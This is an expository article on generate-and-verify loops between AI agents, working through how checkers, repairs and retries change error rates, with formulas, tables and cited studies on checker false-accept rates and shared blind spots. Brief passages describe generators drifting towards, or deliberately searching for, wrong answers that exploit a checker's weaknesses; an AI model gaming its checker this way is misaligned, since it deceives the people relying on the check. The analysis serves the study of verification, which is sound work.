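# Generate-and-verify loops between AI agents, and how far each round of checking reduces errors

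## What a generate-and-verify loop is and how its errors are counted

A generate-and-verify loop is a way of organising AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps, usually with tools such as a web browser or a command line. One agent, the generator, proposes an answer, and a second, the checker, judges it. If the checker finds the answer wrong, the generator revises or replaces it, and the cycle repeats until the checker accepts an answer or the loop reaches its limit. Developers use these loops for computer code, mathematical proofs, spreadsheets and research briefs, where a model's first attempt often looks finished but contains an error.

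Generate-and-verify loops and their checkers go by several names. *Evaluator optimizer* (2024), a programming guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses its title as the name for the whole pattern. Other authors call the checker a verifier, critic, reviewer, judge or grader. The checker can be a language model, a suite of software tests or a proof-checking program.

### One cycle, step by step

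Anthropic offers developers a ready-made loop, described in its manual, *Define outcomes*. The user writes a description of the work for the generator and a rubric, a list of criteria, for the checker. Nowicki and Bhat (2026) published the record of one run in *Outcomes*. The generator had to write a one-page brief on the economics of fast-charging stations for electric cars. The checker fetched every page the brief cited, searched it for the quoted words, and compared the brief with a checklist of seven topics. The first draft covered five. The checker sent it back because it put no number on demand charges and cited a news article where the rubric required a company's annual or quarterly report to the US securities regulator. The generator added the number but cited a press release attached to a different filing, so the checker rejected the brief again. The checker accepted the third version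 about 13 minutes after the run began.

The checker in that run worked in a separate context that held the rubric and the brief but none of the generator's reasoning, because a checker that reads the generator's justifications may come to share its mistakes. How much to hide is unclear. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, gave a separate critic a fresh context and let it run its own tests on the finished work but not edit it. Some critics saw only the generator's changes, while others also saw the full record of how the generator had worked. On a set of command-line tasks, critics with the full record raised accuracy by 8.4 and 9.5 percentage points in two versions, compared with 5.9 and 6.9 for critics without it. On a set of software repairs, the full record helped in one version and hurt in the other.

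A checker can reject an answer with or without comments. Comments give the generator something to work on only if they are specific and the checker has noticed the fault. Anthropic's loop ends when the checker accepts the answer or when it reaches a cap, three iterations by default and twenty at most, after which no further evaluation runs. Designs differ in what the user receives if the loop reaches the cap first. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) mathematically models a loop that withholds the answer, while other loops return the last version even though the checker hasn't accepted it.

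An early example of the latter is *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), in which a single model wrote an answer, criticised it and rewrote it, up to four times, and delivered the last version. On a task of rewriting text to reverse its sentiment, the score was 43.2 with specific comments, 31.2 with generic ones and zero with none. On mathematics the method gained almost nothing, because the model could not find its own errors. ChatGPT commented that everything looked good in 94% of cases. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had a model reflect in writing on a failed attempt, keep the note in memory and start afresh. In its question-answering experiment, though, attempts were marked as failed by comparing them with the correct answer. A loop in ordinary use has no such signal, so the gains in that experiment do not show what it would achieve.

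Majority voting differs from a generate-and-verify loop because it delivers the most common of several answers to one question, without judging whether any particular answer is right. In debate, several agents criticise and revise a shared answer as peers, whereas a generate-and-verify loop separates proposing answers from judging them.

### Three operations that studies call a round

Studies report the progress of a loop in rounds, and they use the word for at least three operations.

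A *repeated check* puts an unchanged answer through another check, and the loop delivers the answer only if it passes every check. Aksu analyses stacks of checkers that work this way. A *repair* revises the answer using the checker's comments. Zhang and colleagues count each repair as a round. They count extra critics separately, because several critics can read one version and pool their comments before the generator revises it. A *retry* discards the rejected answer and has the generator produce a new one. Reflexion is mostly a retry loop, but its generator carries its notes into the next attempt.

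Many systems mix these, and a single final score then hides which of them did the work. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise but Uncoupled*, took care to separate them on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. Their reviewer could comment on an answer before the system submitted it (repair). If an outside evaluator then failed the submission, the system could try again (retry). A single agent without a reviewer solved 57.4% of the problems on its first submission and 78.8% after retries. A team with a planner and a reviewer solved 72.8% and 85.2%. So the team led by 15.4 points before any retry and by only 6.4 at the end, and someone who saw only the final scores would take the team's internal work to be worth less than half of what it contributed to first submissions. (The team also used about eight times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes.)

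Error figures for repeated checks, repairs and retries do not measure the same thing. A repeated check can only withhold answers, so it changes the error rate only by reducing the number of answers delivered. A repair changes the answer, for better or worse, and the loop can still respond to every question. A retry mostly provides answers to questions that had no accepted answer. If the new answers are no better than the first ones and the checker is no stricter, more questions get an answer but the share of errors among accepted answers stays the same. Studies also differ in whether they divide the errors by the number of answers accepted or by the number of questions asked.

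### Counting errors in 1,000 answers

Suppose a generator answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong, a *raw error rate* of 20%. The checker passes 30% of wrong answers, so its *false-accept rate*, α, is 0.3 and its *catch rate* is 70%. It passes 90% of correct answers, so its *true-accept rate*, τ, is 0.9, and it raises a *false alarm* on the remaining 10%. One check sorts the answers as follows.

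| | Passed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Correct answers | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| All answers | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

If the loop delivers what passed and nothing else, the user receives 780 answers, 60 of them wrong. The *delivered error rate* is 60/780, or 7.7%, and the *yield*, the share of questions for which the loop delivers any answer, is 78%. With *e* for the raw error rate, the general formula is

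$$\text{delivered error rate} = \frac{e\,\alpha}{e\,\alpha + (1-e)\,\tau} = \frac{0.2 \times 0.3}{0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.9} \approx 0.077.$$

More than a third of the rejected answers, 80 of 220, were correct. When a generator gets one of these back to revise, it has no error to fix and may well introduce one.

The checker in the example is somewhat better than those in two recent measurements. In *TeamBench* (2026), a test of agents in separate roles, the checkers accepted 49.4% of failing work and rejected 6.6% of valid work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents that checked their own work on command-line tasks. On average, the agents caught 61.4% of their wrong solutions and passed 90.3% of the correct ones, which is close to the example. But only 51.5% of the solutions that passed were correct, compared with 92.3%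 in the example. According to the formula, most of that gap comes from a higher raw error rate. If the averages are taken at face value, roughly seven in ten first solutions were wrong. The same checker can leave one generator with an error rate below 10% and another with a rate close to 50%, so a delivered error rate reveals little about the checker unless the raw rate is also given.

A loop can lower the delivered error rate without correcting any answers. In the example, the rate fell from 20% to 7.7% because the loop withheld 220 answers, most of them wrong. The number of correct answers reaching the user also fell, from 800 to 720. Aksu defines reliability and coverage (his term for yield) separately because a system can raise its reliability simply by refusing more questions.

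The loop could instead have the generator repair the rejected answers and deliver every result without a second check. Luo and colleagues found that agents successfully repaired 49.4% of the errors they detected. If the generator likewise corrects half of the 140 detected errors, and the 80 false alarms are still correct after revision, then 60 + 70 = 130 of the 1,000 delivered answers are wrong. The delivered error rate is 13%, well above the withholding loop's 7.7%, but the user gets 870 correct answers instead of 720. Which loop is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with a missing one. A user may prefer no answer when asking about a medical dose, but probably not when asking for a first draft of a report.

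The assumption that false alarms do no harm is generous. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives a condition for when repair pays, using two further rates: the fix rate *r*, the share of caught errors that the generator repairs, and the breakage rate *b*, the share of falsely flagged correct answers that it damages. In the notation used here, repair reduces errors only if

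$$e\,(1-\alpha)\,r > (1-e)\,(1-\tau)\,b.$$

In the example, with half the caught errors repaired, the round does net harm only if the generator ruins more than 70 of the 80 correct answers sent back. A better generator can ruin only a smaller share before the round does net harm. If only 50 of the 1,000 answers start out wrong, the same checker catches 35 of them, and the generator repairs 17 or 18. The checker also sends back 95 correct answers, and ruining about one in five of those cancels the gain.

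The table doesn't show which kinds of wrong answers the 60 survivors are. They may be a random 30% of every kind, or they may all be of one kind that the checker passes every time, such as a misreading of the question that both generator and checker are prone to make. A kind of wrong answer that a checker always or nearly always passes is called a *blind spot*. (Some authors use the term for the overall false-accept rate α, which does not distinguish the two cases.) Both cases leave 60 wrong answers after one check, but they differ in how many a second check would catch. The *error correlation* ρ measures how strongly two checks tend to fail together on the same wrong answer. A second, equally good check would catch 70% of the survivors if ρ = 0 and none if ρ = 1.

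### Why the loop cannot measure its own error rate

All the figures above can be calculated only if we know which 200 answers were wrong. This requires *ground truth*, a record of which answers are correct that does not come from the loop's own checker. It may be an answer key, a set of tests hidden from the agents, or careful human review. Luo and colleagues obtained theirs by rebuilding each agent's first complete solution in a fresh environment and running the benchmark's official grader on it. A loop in ordinary use has no ground truth, because if it were available, as *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) points out, "one would simply verify with it".

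Without ground truth, the operator sees only two numbers from the first round: 780 passed and 220 rejected. Many combinations of generator and checker produce these numbers. For example, if a worse generator gives 400 wrong answers in 1,000, a laxer checker with α = 0.6 and τ still 0.9 passes 240 wrong answers and 540 correct ones, again 780 in all. The delivered error rate is now 30.8%, four times as high, but the operator sees the same two numbers. In a real loop run by Rajput and colleagues, the error rate was near 3% according to the checker's verdicts but between 14% and 32% according to the answer key.

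Statisticians have a standard correction for this problem, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models as judges. If *P* is the share of answers that pass, the generator's true accuracy is

$$1 - e = \frac{P - \alpha}{\tau - \alpha}.$$

For the first checker this gives (0.78 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 0.8, as it should, and for the laxer one it gives 0.6. But the calculation requires α and τ, which cannot be determined from the pass rate alone. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates them from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both humans and the model have judged. The sample can be small compared with the loop's output, so the operator does not need ground truth for every answer.

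The answers used to measure a checker's error rate have to resemble those the loop actually produces. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) calibrates its method on labelled records of entire past runs instead of isolated answers, because a generator that receives the checker's earlier verdicts can drift towards answers that exploit the checker's weaknesses. A false-accept rate measured on first drafts may therefore be too low for third drafts.

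## What theory predicts when checks fail independently

The simplest theory of these loops assumes that the false-accept rate stays the same throughout. A checker with a rate of 0.3 would pass 30% of wrong first drafts, 30% of wrong third drafts, and 30% of the wrong answers that another checker has already passed. Statisticians call such checks conditionally independent, which means that once we know whether an answer is correct, knowing one verdict doesn't help us predict the next. Real checks seldom meet this condition, but assuming it gives us short formulas to compare with measured loops. Repeated checks, repairs and retries each have their own formula, and the error rate behaves quite differently in each.

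### Repeated checks multiply the odds

Repeated checks are easiest to follow in odds. The odds of error are the number of wrong answers divided by the number of correct ones, so 200 wrong and 800 correct answers give odds of 0.25. A check keeps a share α of the wrong answers and a share τ of the correct ones. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the odds among the answers that pass are the old odds times α/τ. A second independent check multiplies them by the same factor again, and after *k* checks

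$$\frac{e_k}{1-e_k} = \frac{e}{1-e}\left(\frac{\alpha}{\tau}\right)^k.$$

Aksu calls this the verification odds law and writes it for the odds of being correct, which each check multiplies by τ/α. In the running example, α/τ is 0.3/0.9, so each check divides the odds of error by three.

| Checks passed | Wrong answers left | Correct answers left | Delivered error rate | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
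| 0 | 200 | 800 | 20% | 100% |
| 1 | 60 | 720 | 7.7% | 78% |
| 2 | 18 | 648 | 2.7% | 67% |
| 3 | 5 | 583 | 0.9% | 59% |

The error rate falls exponentially, but each check withholds more correct answers per error caught than the one before. The first check withholds 80 correct answers and stops 140 wrong ones, while the third withholds 65 and stops 13, or about five correct answers withheld per error caught. That ratio triples with every further check. Reaching an error rate of 0.1% takes six checks and leaves a yield of 42.5%.

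Aksu's own worked example starts with a much worse generator, which is wrong 45% of the time, and a checker with α = 0.2 and τ = 0.8. Five checks reduce the error rate to 0.08%. He estimates that a majority vote among the generator's answers would need about 1,400 samples to match that, while generating and checking answers would take a few dozen calls. That total includes generating replacements for rejected answers, because only about 18 of every 100 first answers would pass all five checks.

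The delivered error rate depends on the ratio α/τ, not just on the false-accept rate. A strict checker that passes 10% of wrong answers and 30% of correct ones has the same ratio as the checker in the example. Its delivered error rate after one check is therefore also 7.7%, but its yield is 26% instead of 78%. The checkers in *TeamBench* have a ratio of 0.53. If their errors were independent, three checks would reduce the example's error rate from 20% to 3.6%, which is four times the error rate in the table.

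If α equals τ, the checker passes wrong and correct answers equally often, and adding more checks doesn't help. Aksu compares this threshold to the one for building reliable machines from unreliable parts, a problem the mathematician John von Neumann posed in a 1956 paper. Von Neumann and later theorists showed that redundancy and error correction can make a computation as reliable as desired if its components exceed some critical quality. In a stack of checks, the ratio of τ to α corresponds to component quality. Von Neumann also assumed that every component has a constant chance of failing. The odds law makes a similar assumption, and Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, argues that this assumption fails in practice because checkers share blind spots with generators.

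A loop can deliver any answer that a majority of checks accept, instead of requiring every check to pass. Iyengar (2026) analyses this rule in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*. With three independent checks of the kind in the example, a majority passes 97.2% of correct answers and 21.6% of wrong ones, which gives a delivered error rate of 5.3% and a yield of 82%. A majority of nine lowers the error rate to 2.4% and withholds fewer than one of the 800 correct answers. That error rate is slightly lower than with two checks that must both pass, and the loop keeps about 150 more correct answers, but it needs nine calls to the checker for every answer. The majority rule suits a user who can make that many calls and wants most questions answered, as long as the nine verdicts are independent.

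### The PRIME bound

Multiplying false-accept rates soon produces tiny numbers. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, built a system for carrying out long algorithms, such as sorting a list or simulating a simple computer. One agent executes the steps, another checks them against the rules of the task, and a third decides whether to continue, retry or go back. The paper takes the checker's false-accept rate to be 5% and the number of iterations to be five, and bounds the chance of accepting an invalid solution by

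$$0.05^5 = 3.125 \times 10^{-7},$$

or about 3 in 10 million. The proof assumes that the iterations are independent. If instead the checker always passed just one wrong solution in 1,000, the true false-accept rate could never fall below 0.1%, which is 3,200 times the bound.

The multiplication has a second problem, even if the checker's errors are independent. It assumes that a wrong answer must pass five checks, but each iteration of PRIME produces a new attempt. One version of the published algorithm votes among the attempts and runs a single final check on the winner. Another version returns the first winner that passes, so extra iterations give wrong answers more chances to pass and can only raise the probability of delivering one.

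The measured results are good, but the error rates are far above the bound. Xu and colleagues report an accuracy of 88.4% with two iterations, 93.8% with five and 94.2% with ten. Between two iterations and ten, the error rate halved, from 11.6% to 5.8%, while the bound shrank by a factor of more than 25 billion. The error rate and the bound are not strictly comparable, because PRIME can still return the attempt with the fewest violations when the checker rejects the final answer. If that attempt is wrong, it counts as an error but not as a false accept. Still, the measured error rate with five iterations, 6.2%, is about 200,000 times the bound of 3 in 10 million.

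### Repair has a floor

The fix rate *r* and breakage rate *b* from Dastidar's condition also give the error rate after a round of repair. With *c* for the catch rate (1 − α) and *f* for the false-alarm rate (1 − τ), it is

$$e' = e\,(1 - cr) + (1-e)\,fb.$$

The first term counts the errors that survive, and the second counts the new ones. Dastidar's model covers only one round, but if the four rates stay constant, we can apply the equation again for each further round.

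This example uses the same checker as before, with *c* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.1, and assumes that the generator fixes 60% of the flagged errors and breaks 20% of the flagged correct answers. In the first round, the checker catches 140 of the 200 errors, and the generator fixes 84 of them. The checker also flags 80 correct answers, and the generator breaks 16 of them. That leaves 132 wrong answers, or 13.2%. The next two rounds bring the error rate to 9.4% and then 7.3%.

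The rate does not go on falling to zero. As errors become rarer there are fewer left to fix, while the number of correct answers at risk grows slightly. The two flows balance when *e·cr* = (1 − *e*)·*fb*, which gives a floor of

$$e^* = \frac{fb}{fb + cr} = \frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.42} \approx 4.5\%.$$

At that point the generator fixes about 19 answers in each round and breaks about 19 others. Each round closes the same fraction of the remaining gap to the floor, 44% in this example, so most of the benefit comes in the early rounds.

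A round of checking meets Dastidar's condition for being useful, that it must fix more answers than it breaks, exactly when the error rate is above the floor. Below the floor, a round does harm. If a better generator started with 2% of its answers wrong and the four rates stayed the same, one round would raise the error rate to 3.1% and a second to 3.7%. The floor depends only on the four rates, not on the starting error rate. In this example, false alarms matter more than missed errors. Halving either the false-alarm rate or the breakage rate lowers the floor to 2.3%, whereas raising the catch rate from 70% to 90% lowers it only to 3.6%.

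Some experiments support this curve. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived an equivalent formula for accuracy, using two measures from *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024): the chance that a model keeps a correct answer when it reconsiders (1 − *fb* here) and the chance that it corrects a wrong one (*cr*). They estimated both from a single round, for eight models on eight datasets, and the accuracy they predicted over five rounds closely matched what they measured. Changing the starting accuracy did not change the final accuracy, as the formula requires. But their loop had no separate checker; the model was given the same question again with its last answer. Yang and colleagues left loops with outside feedback to future work. Their results are good evidence that self-correction plateaus, but weaker evidence that the rates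 stay constant when another agent supplies the comments.

One reason for doubt is that the generator drifts towards answers that exploit the checker's weaknesses. Aksu considers the extreme case, a generator that searches for wrong answers the checker will accept. The odds law still holds, but α becomes the false-accept rate against the worst answers the generator can find. If that rate is as high as τ, the check contributes nothing, however well the checker did on ordinary errors.

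The recurrence also assumes that every round rechecks every answer, including those that have already passed. Many loops, including Anthropic's, stop as soon as the checker accepts. In the example, 60 wrong answers pass the first check, and such a loop never rechecks them. Once all the remaining answers have passed, the final error rate is 9.2%, about twice the floor. Much of the benefit of later rounds therefore depends on rechecking accepted work, which takes more compute.

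Three full rounds of repair deliver 927 correct answers and 73 wrong ones, while three repeated checks deliver 583 correct and 5 wrong. If the loop then checks the repaired answers once more and withholds those that fail, the error rate falls to 2.5% with a yield of 86%. Two repeated checks of the first drafts reach almost the same error rate, 2.7%, but with a yield of only 67%.

### Retrying until an answer passes

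Suppose first that all 1,000 questions are equally hard, so each new answer has an 80% chance of being correct. The checker then rejects 22% of attempts in every round. If the generator retries until an answer passes, it needs 1.28 attempts per question on average. Retrying raises the yield to 100%, but the error rate among delivered answers stays at 7.7%, the same as after a single check.

Iyengar proves the general formula. With *a* = τ(1 − *e*) for the chance that an attempt is correct and passes, and *s* for the chance that it passes at all, the probability of delivering a correct answer within *N* attempts is

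$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

The term in brackets is the chance that at least one attempt passes, and it approaches 1 as *N* grows. The fraction *a*/*s* is the share of passing answers that are correct, here 92.3%. This share does not depend on *N*, so more attempts cannot raise the chance of returning a correct answer above it, and only a checker with α = 0 removes this limit.

On these figures, retrying leaves fewer errors than a repair loop that stops at the first acceptance (7.7% against 9.2%), because a new answer is correct 80% of the time and a repair succeeds only 60% of the time. But questions are never all equally hard. Iyengar gives an example in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, attempts 128 competition mathematics problems. Its attempts succeed 27% of the time on average. If the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at a problem would include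 at least one correct solution 96% of the time. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

Suppose the generator answers 800 of the 1,000 questions correctly 95% of the time and the other 200 only 20% of the time. The raw error rate is still 20%, and the checker is equally good on hard and easy questions. The results now depend on how many attempts the loop allows.

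| Attempts allowed | Correct answers delivered | Wrong answers delivered | Delivered error rate | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 720 | 60 | 7.7% | 78% |
| 2 | 830 | 89 | 9.7% | 92% |
| 3 | 853 | 106 | 11.0% | 96% |
| 4 | 862 | 115 | 11.8% | 98% |
| No limit | 872 | 128 | 12.8% | 100% |

The error rate rises with every retry. Most easy questions pass on the first attempt, so later attempts are mainly at hard ones. Each attempt at a hard question has an 18% chance of producing a correct answer that passes and a 24% chance of producing a wrong answer that passes, so the loop is more likely to end with a wrong answer than a correct one. The 200 hard questions account for 114 of the 128 wrong answers delivered.

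The value of later attempts depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The fourth attempt adds about nine correct answers and slightly more wrong ones, so if one wrong answer cancels the benefit of one correct answer, the loop should stop after three attempts. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, even the second attempt is a net loss. Requiring each attempt to pass two independent checks would help more than any limit on retries. It would cut the final error rate from 12.8% to 6.6% at full yield, but would take more attempts.

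### Resampling against incomplete tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this pattern in an early experiment on retries, using two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the tests that came with each task as the checker and a much larger set, from extended versions of the collections, as the ground truth. For most models they generated at least 200 programs for each HumanEval task and 50 for each MBPP task.

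Some programs passed the original tests and failed the larger set. One task was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program turned decimals into whole numbers, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Such a program will pass those tests every time, so running them again would not catch the error.

Programs that passed were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. This limited how accurate those models could become through retries. Even with unlimited attempts, many of them could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models.

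Stroebl and colleagues also studied the effect of increasing the number of attempts. They gave each correct program a value of 1, subtracted between 0 and 8 for each wrong program that passed, and averaged over 1,000 random orderings of the samples. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even though attempts carried no penalty. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts. Their explanation, also given in the table above, is that most tasks were either easy or hard, and late attempts went to the hard ones.

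They fitted a statistical model with two such groups to the results of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In the fitted model, 58% of tasks are easy, and Llama solves the easy tasks 87% of the time and the hard ones 13% of the time. The tests pass every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. With these rates, the calculation above gives a delivered error rate of 16% after one attempt and 28% with unlimited retries. The share of wrong programs among those that passed rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

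Iyengar returned to the same data in 2026 and found that, on HumanEval, wrong programs passed the original tests more often when a more capable model wrote them, from 1.5% of the time for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication. It looks like the opposite result, but the two papers measure different things. Stroebl and colleagues mostly report the share of passing programs that are wrong, while Iyengar reports the share of wrong programs that pass, which is α. Both results can hold because a stronger model can make far fewer errors even if the tests miss a larger share of them. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90% of the time, and the tests pass every correct program. With Iyengar's two values of α, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's.

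This matters for all three formulas because each treats α as a property of the checker. If α also depends on the generator, an operator who upgrades the generator has to measure α again. Some checkers allow a correction through their passing score, but a fixed set of tests has no passing score to adjust. Iyengar examined 19 reward models, which give each answer a score instead of a verdict. At a fixed passing score, wrong answers from the larger of two Llama models passed more often in 16 of the 19 cases. The difference disappeared once Iyengar adjusted the passing score so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed.

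The best passing score also depends on how many attempts the loop can make. Iyengar studied an agent with a language model as its checker on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software. When the agent had one attempt, the checker lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct repairs that the agent had no chance to replace. A lenient checker was best with two attempts, and a stricter one was best with four or more.

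Iyengar then tested how well the theory can use a small labelled sample to predict the results of many attempts. With a simulated checker, the forecasts for up to 8,192 attempts were off by 1.9 percentage points on average, compared with 7.6 for a curve fitted to the early results. With real tests on programming-contest problems, the advantage was much smaller, 2.1 points against 2.8. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecasts were off by 5.4 points when they used the checker's average accuracy for every problem. The checker was more lenient on easy problems, and letting its accuracy vary from problem to problem halved the error to 2.7 points.

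## What theory predicts when checks share blind spots

The formulas for independent checks assume that every wrong answer is equally likely to be caught, but a real checker may catch nearly all errors of one kind and miss nearly all errors of another. Aksu's odds law does not cover partly correlated checks, which Aksu left as an open problem. Han took it up a month later.

### Why later checks catch less

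Han gives each wrong answer its own chance *x* of passing a check. Given *x*, the checks are independent, so an answer with *x* = 0.9 passes two checks 81% of the time. This setup fits a single language model that judges the same answer several times with some randomness in its output, as well as several checkers from one family with the same weaknesses. The false-accept rate α is the average of *x* over the generator's wrong answers.

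Suppose that 100 of the 200 wrong answers in the running example have *x* = 0.1 and the other 100 have *x* = 0.5. The average is still 0.3, and the first check still leaves 60 errors, but 50 of them have *x* = 0.5. The second check leaves 26 errors, whereas independent checks would leave 18. The second check catches 57% of the errors that reach it, and the third catches just over half. The checker is as good as before, but the errors that reach later checks are mostly the ones it is more likely to miss.

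In general, a wrong answer survives *k* checks with probability equal to the average of *x* to the power *k*. Statisticians call this average the *k*-th moment of the distribution, written *m*ₖ. If the checker passes every correct answer with the same probability τ, the odds of error after *k* checks are

$$\frac{e_k}{1-e_k} = \frac{e}{1-e}\cdot\frac{m_k}{\tau^k}.$$

If *x* is the same for every wrong answer, *m*ₖ equals αᵏ and the formula reduces to the odds law. If *x* varies at all, *m*ₖ exceeds αᵏ from the second check onwards, so the odds law is exact for one check but too optimistic for more. Han also proves that each check adds less evidence than the one before, whatever the shape of the distribution.

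The error correlation ρ depends only on the first two moments:

$$\rho = \frac{m_2-\alpha^2}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}.$$

A wrong answer that has passed one check passes the next with probability α + ρ(1 − α). With α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.3, this is 51%, so a second check catches only about half of the errors the first missed.

### From exponential decline to a power law

Predictions beyond the second check require the whole distribution of *x*. Han mostly uses the Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, here called *u* and *v*. Its mean is *u*/(*u* + *v*), its correlation is ρ = 1/(*u* + *v* + 1), and its moments have a simple exact form:

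$$m_k = \frac{u}{u+v}\cdot\frac{u+1}{u+v+1}\cdots\frac{u+k-1}{u+v+k-1}.$$

Each fraction is the share of the remaining errors that the next check misses. The fractions rise towards 1, so each check catches a smaller share of the remaining errors than the one before.

For α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.3, the parameters are *u* = 0.7 and *v* ≈ 1.63. On this curve, about 57 of the 200 wrong answers pass a check less than 10% of the time, and about 3 pass more than 90% of the time. With τ still at 0.9, the running example now gives the following results.

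| Checks passed | Wrong answers left if independent | Wrong answers left if ρ = 0.3 | Share of remaining errors this check catches (ρ = 0.3) | Delivered error rate if independent | Delivered error rate if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 70% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 18 | 31 | 49% | 2.7% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 5 | 19 | 38% | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 26% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 4 | 14% | below 0.001% | 1.3% |

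After three checks, the delivered error rate in the Beta case is more than three times what independence predicts. The ratio keeps growing because surviving errors fall exponentially with the number of checks, *k*, under independence, but eventually fall only in proportion to *k*⁻ᵛ in the Beta case. Going from ten checks to twenty divides the surviving errors by about 170,000 under independence and by 2.9 in the Beta case. To let through no more than one wrong answer in 1,000, a loop needs six independent checks or 65 correlated ones.

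Han tabulates a similar case with the same α and ρ, a generator that is wrong half the time, and a checker that never rejects a correct answer. Extrapolating from one carefully measured check gives the right error rate after that check but badly underestimates the rate after ten. After five checks, the odds law predicts an error rate of 0.24%, but the true rate in the model is 4.7%, about 20 times higher. After ten checks, it predicts about 6 errors in a million answers, but the true rate is 1.8%, about 3,000 times higher.

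The power law also changes how many checks are worth paying for. If a correct answer became 100 times as valuable and the price of a check stayed the same, an operator with independent checks should add about four more, while one with the correlated checks in this example should run nearly six times as many.

### Errors that no check catches

In the Beta case the surviving errors dwindle slowly towards zero, because every wrong answer has some chance of being caught. Han also considers a true blind spot, a group of wrong answers with *x* = 1. If they make up a share *s* of all wrong answers, *m*ₖ can never fall below *s*. When the checker raises no false alarms, the delivered error rate then has a floor of

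$$\frac{e\,s}{e\,s+(1-e)}.$$

Suppose that 23 of the 200 wrong answers always pass and the other 177 each pass 21% of the time. This mixture has the same average pass rate and almost the same correlation as the Beta curve above, so the two predict almost identical results for the first two checks.

| Checks passed | Wrong answers left, Beta distribution | Wrong answers left, 23 always pass |
|---|---|---|
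| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 31 | 31 |
| 3 | 19 | 25 |
| 5 | 10 | 23 |
| 10 | 4 | 23 |

With no false alarms, the blind spot keeps the delivered error rate at 2.8% or above, however many checks are added. Equivalently, the checks together can improve the odds by a factor of at most 1/*s*, which is 8.7 here. Two independent checks with α = 0.3 and no false alarms would improve the odds by a factor of 11, which is more than any number of checks with this blind spot can achieve.

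Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, reaches a similar floor for repair. In that model several critics examine an answer, the loop flags it if any critic objects, and the generator then tries to fix it. Let *s* again be the share of errors in a blind spot common to all the critics, *D* the chance that at least one critic flags an error outside it, and *r* the fix rate. The share of answers still wrong after one round is

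$$e' = e\,\bigl[s+(1-s)(1-rD)\bigr].$$

Adding critics raises *D* towards 1 but leaves *s* unchanged. In the example with 23 permanent blind spots, suppose each critic catches 79% of the other 177 errors and the generator fixes 60% of those flagged. One critic cuts the wrong answers from 200 to 116, three critics cut them to 95, and an unlimited number to 94. If the generator fixed every flagged error, three critics would bring the error rate down to 2.5%, but no number of critics would bring it to 2%, because 23 of the 1,000 answers would stay wrong. Gutiérrez and Han both conclude that past this point the operator needs a different kind of check, such as a new source of evidence, a formal test or a human expert.

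The two models differ in how the error rate behaves above the floor. Gutiérrez's formula for a given number of critics assumes that they err independently on everything outside the blind spot, so the error rate drops quickly and then levels off at the floor. In Han's model, an error can have any chance of passing, so a loop may stall long before it reaches a floor, or stall without having one. Gutiérrez also assumes that a repair never damages a correct answer, whereas in Dastidar's model the floor comes entirely from such damage. A real repair loop could have both shared blind spots and damaging repairs, and its final error rate would then be higher than either Gutiérrez's or Dastidar's model predicts.

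Another calculation in Gutiérrez gives a much more favorable result, in which nine agents would keep the long-run share of false statements below 5%. That calculation omits the blind spot and assumes that the correction rate grows in proportion to the number of agents. When Gutiérrez treats correction as a probability, which cannot exceed 1, the share never falls below 7% with the same inputs. The inputs are illustrative values, not measurements.

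### When extra checks lower reliability

A blind spot does more harm when the checker also raises false alarms. In the running example each check withholds 10% of the remaining correct answers. With the 23 permanent errors, the delivered error rate falls to 4.1% after three checks and then rises, because further checks remove correct answers and almost no wrong ones. After ten checks it is 7.6%, about the same as after one, but the yield has dropped from 78% to 30%.

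The smooth Beta curve leads to the same reversal, but later. The first check passes 30% of wrong answers, and the tenth passes 86% of those that remain. By the fifteenth, the pass rate for wrong answers reaches 90%, the same as for correct ones. The delivered error rate is lowest at that point, at 1.2% with a yield below 19%, and every further check raises it. Six independent checks would have brought the error rate below 0.1%, which no number of these correlated checks can do.

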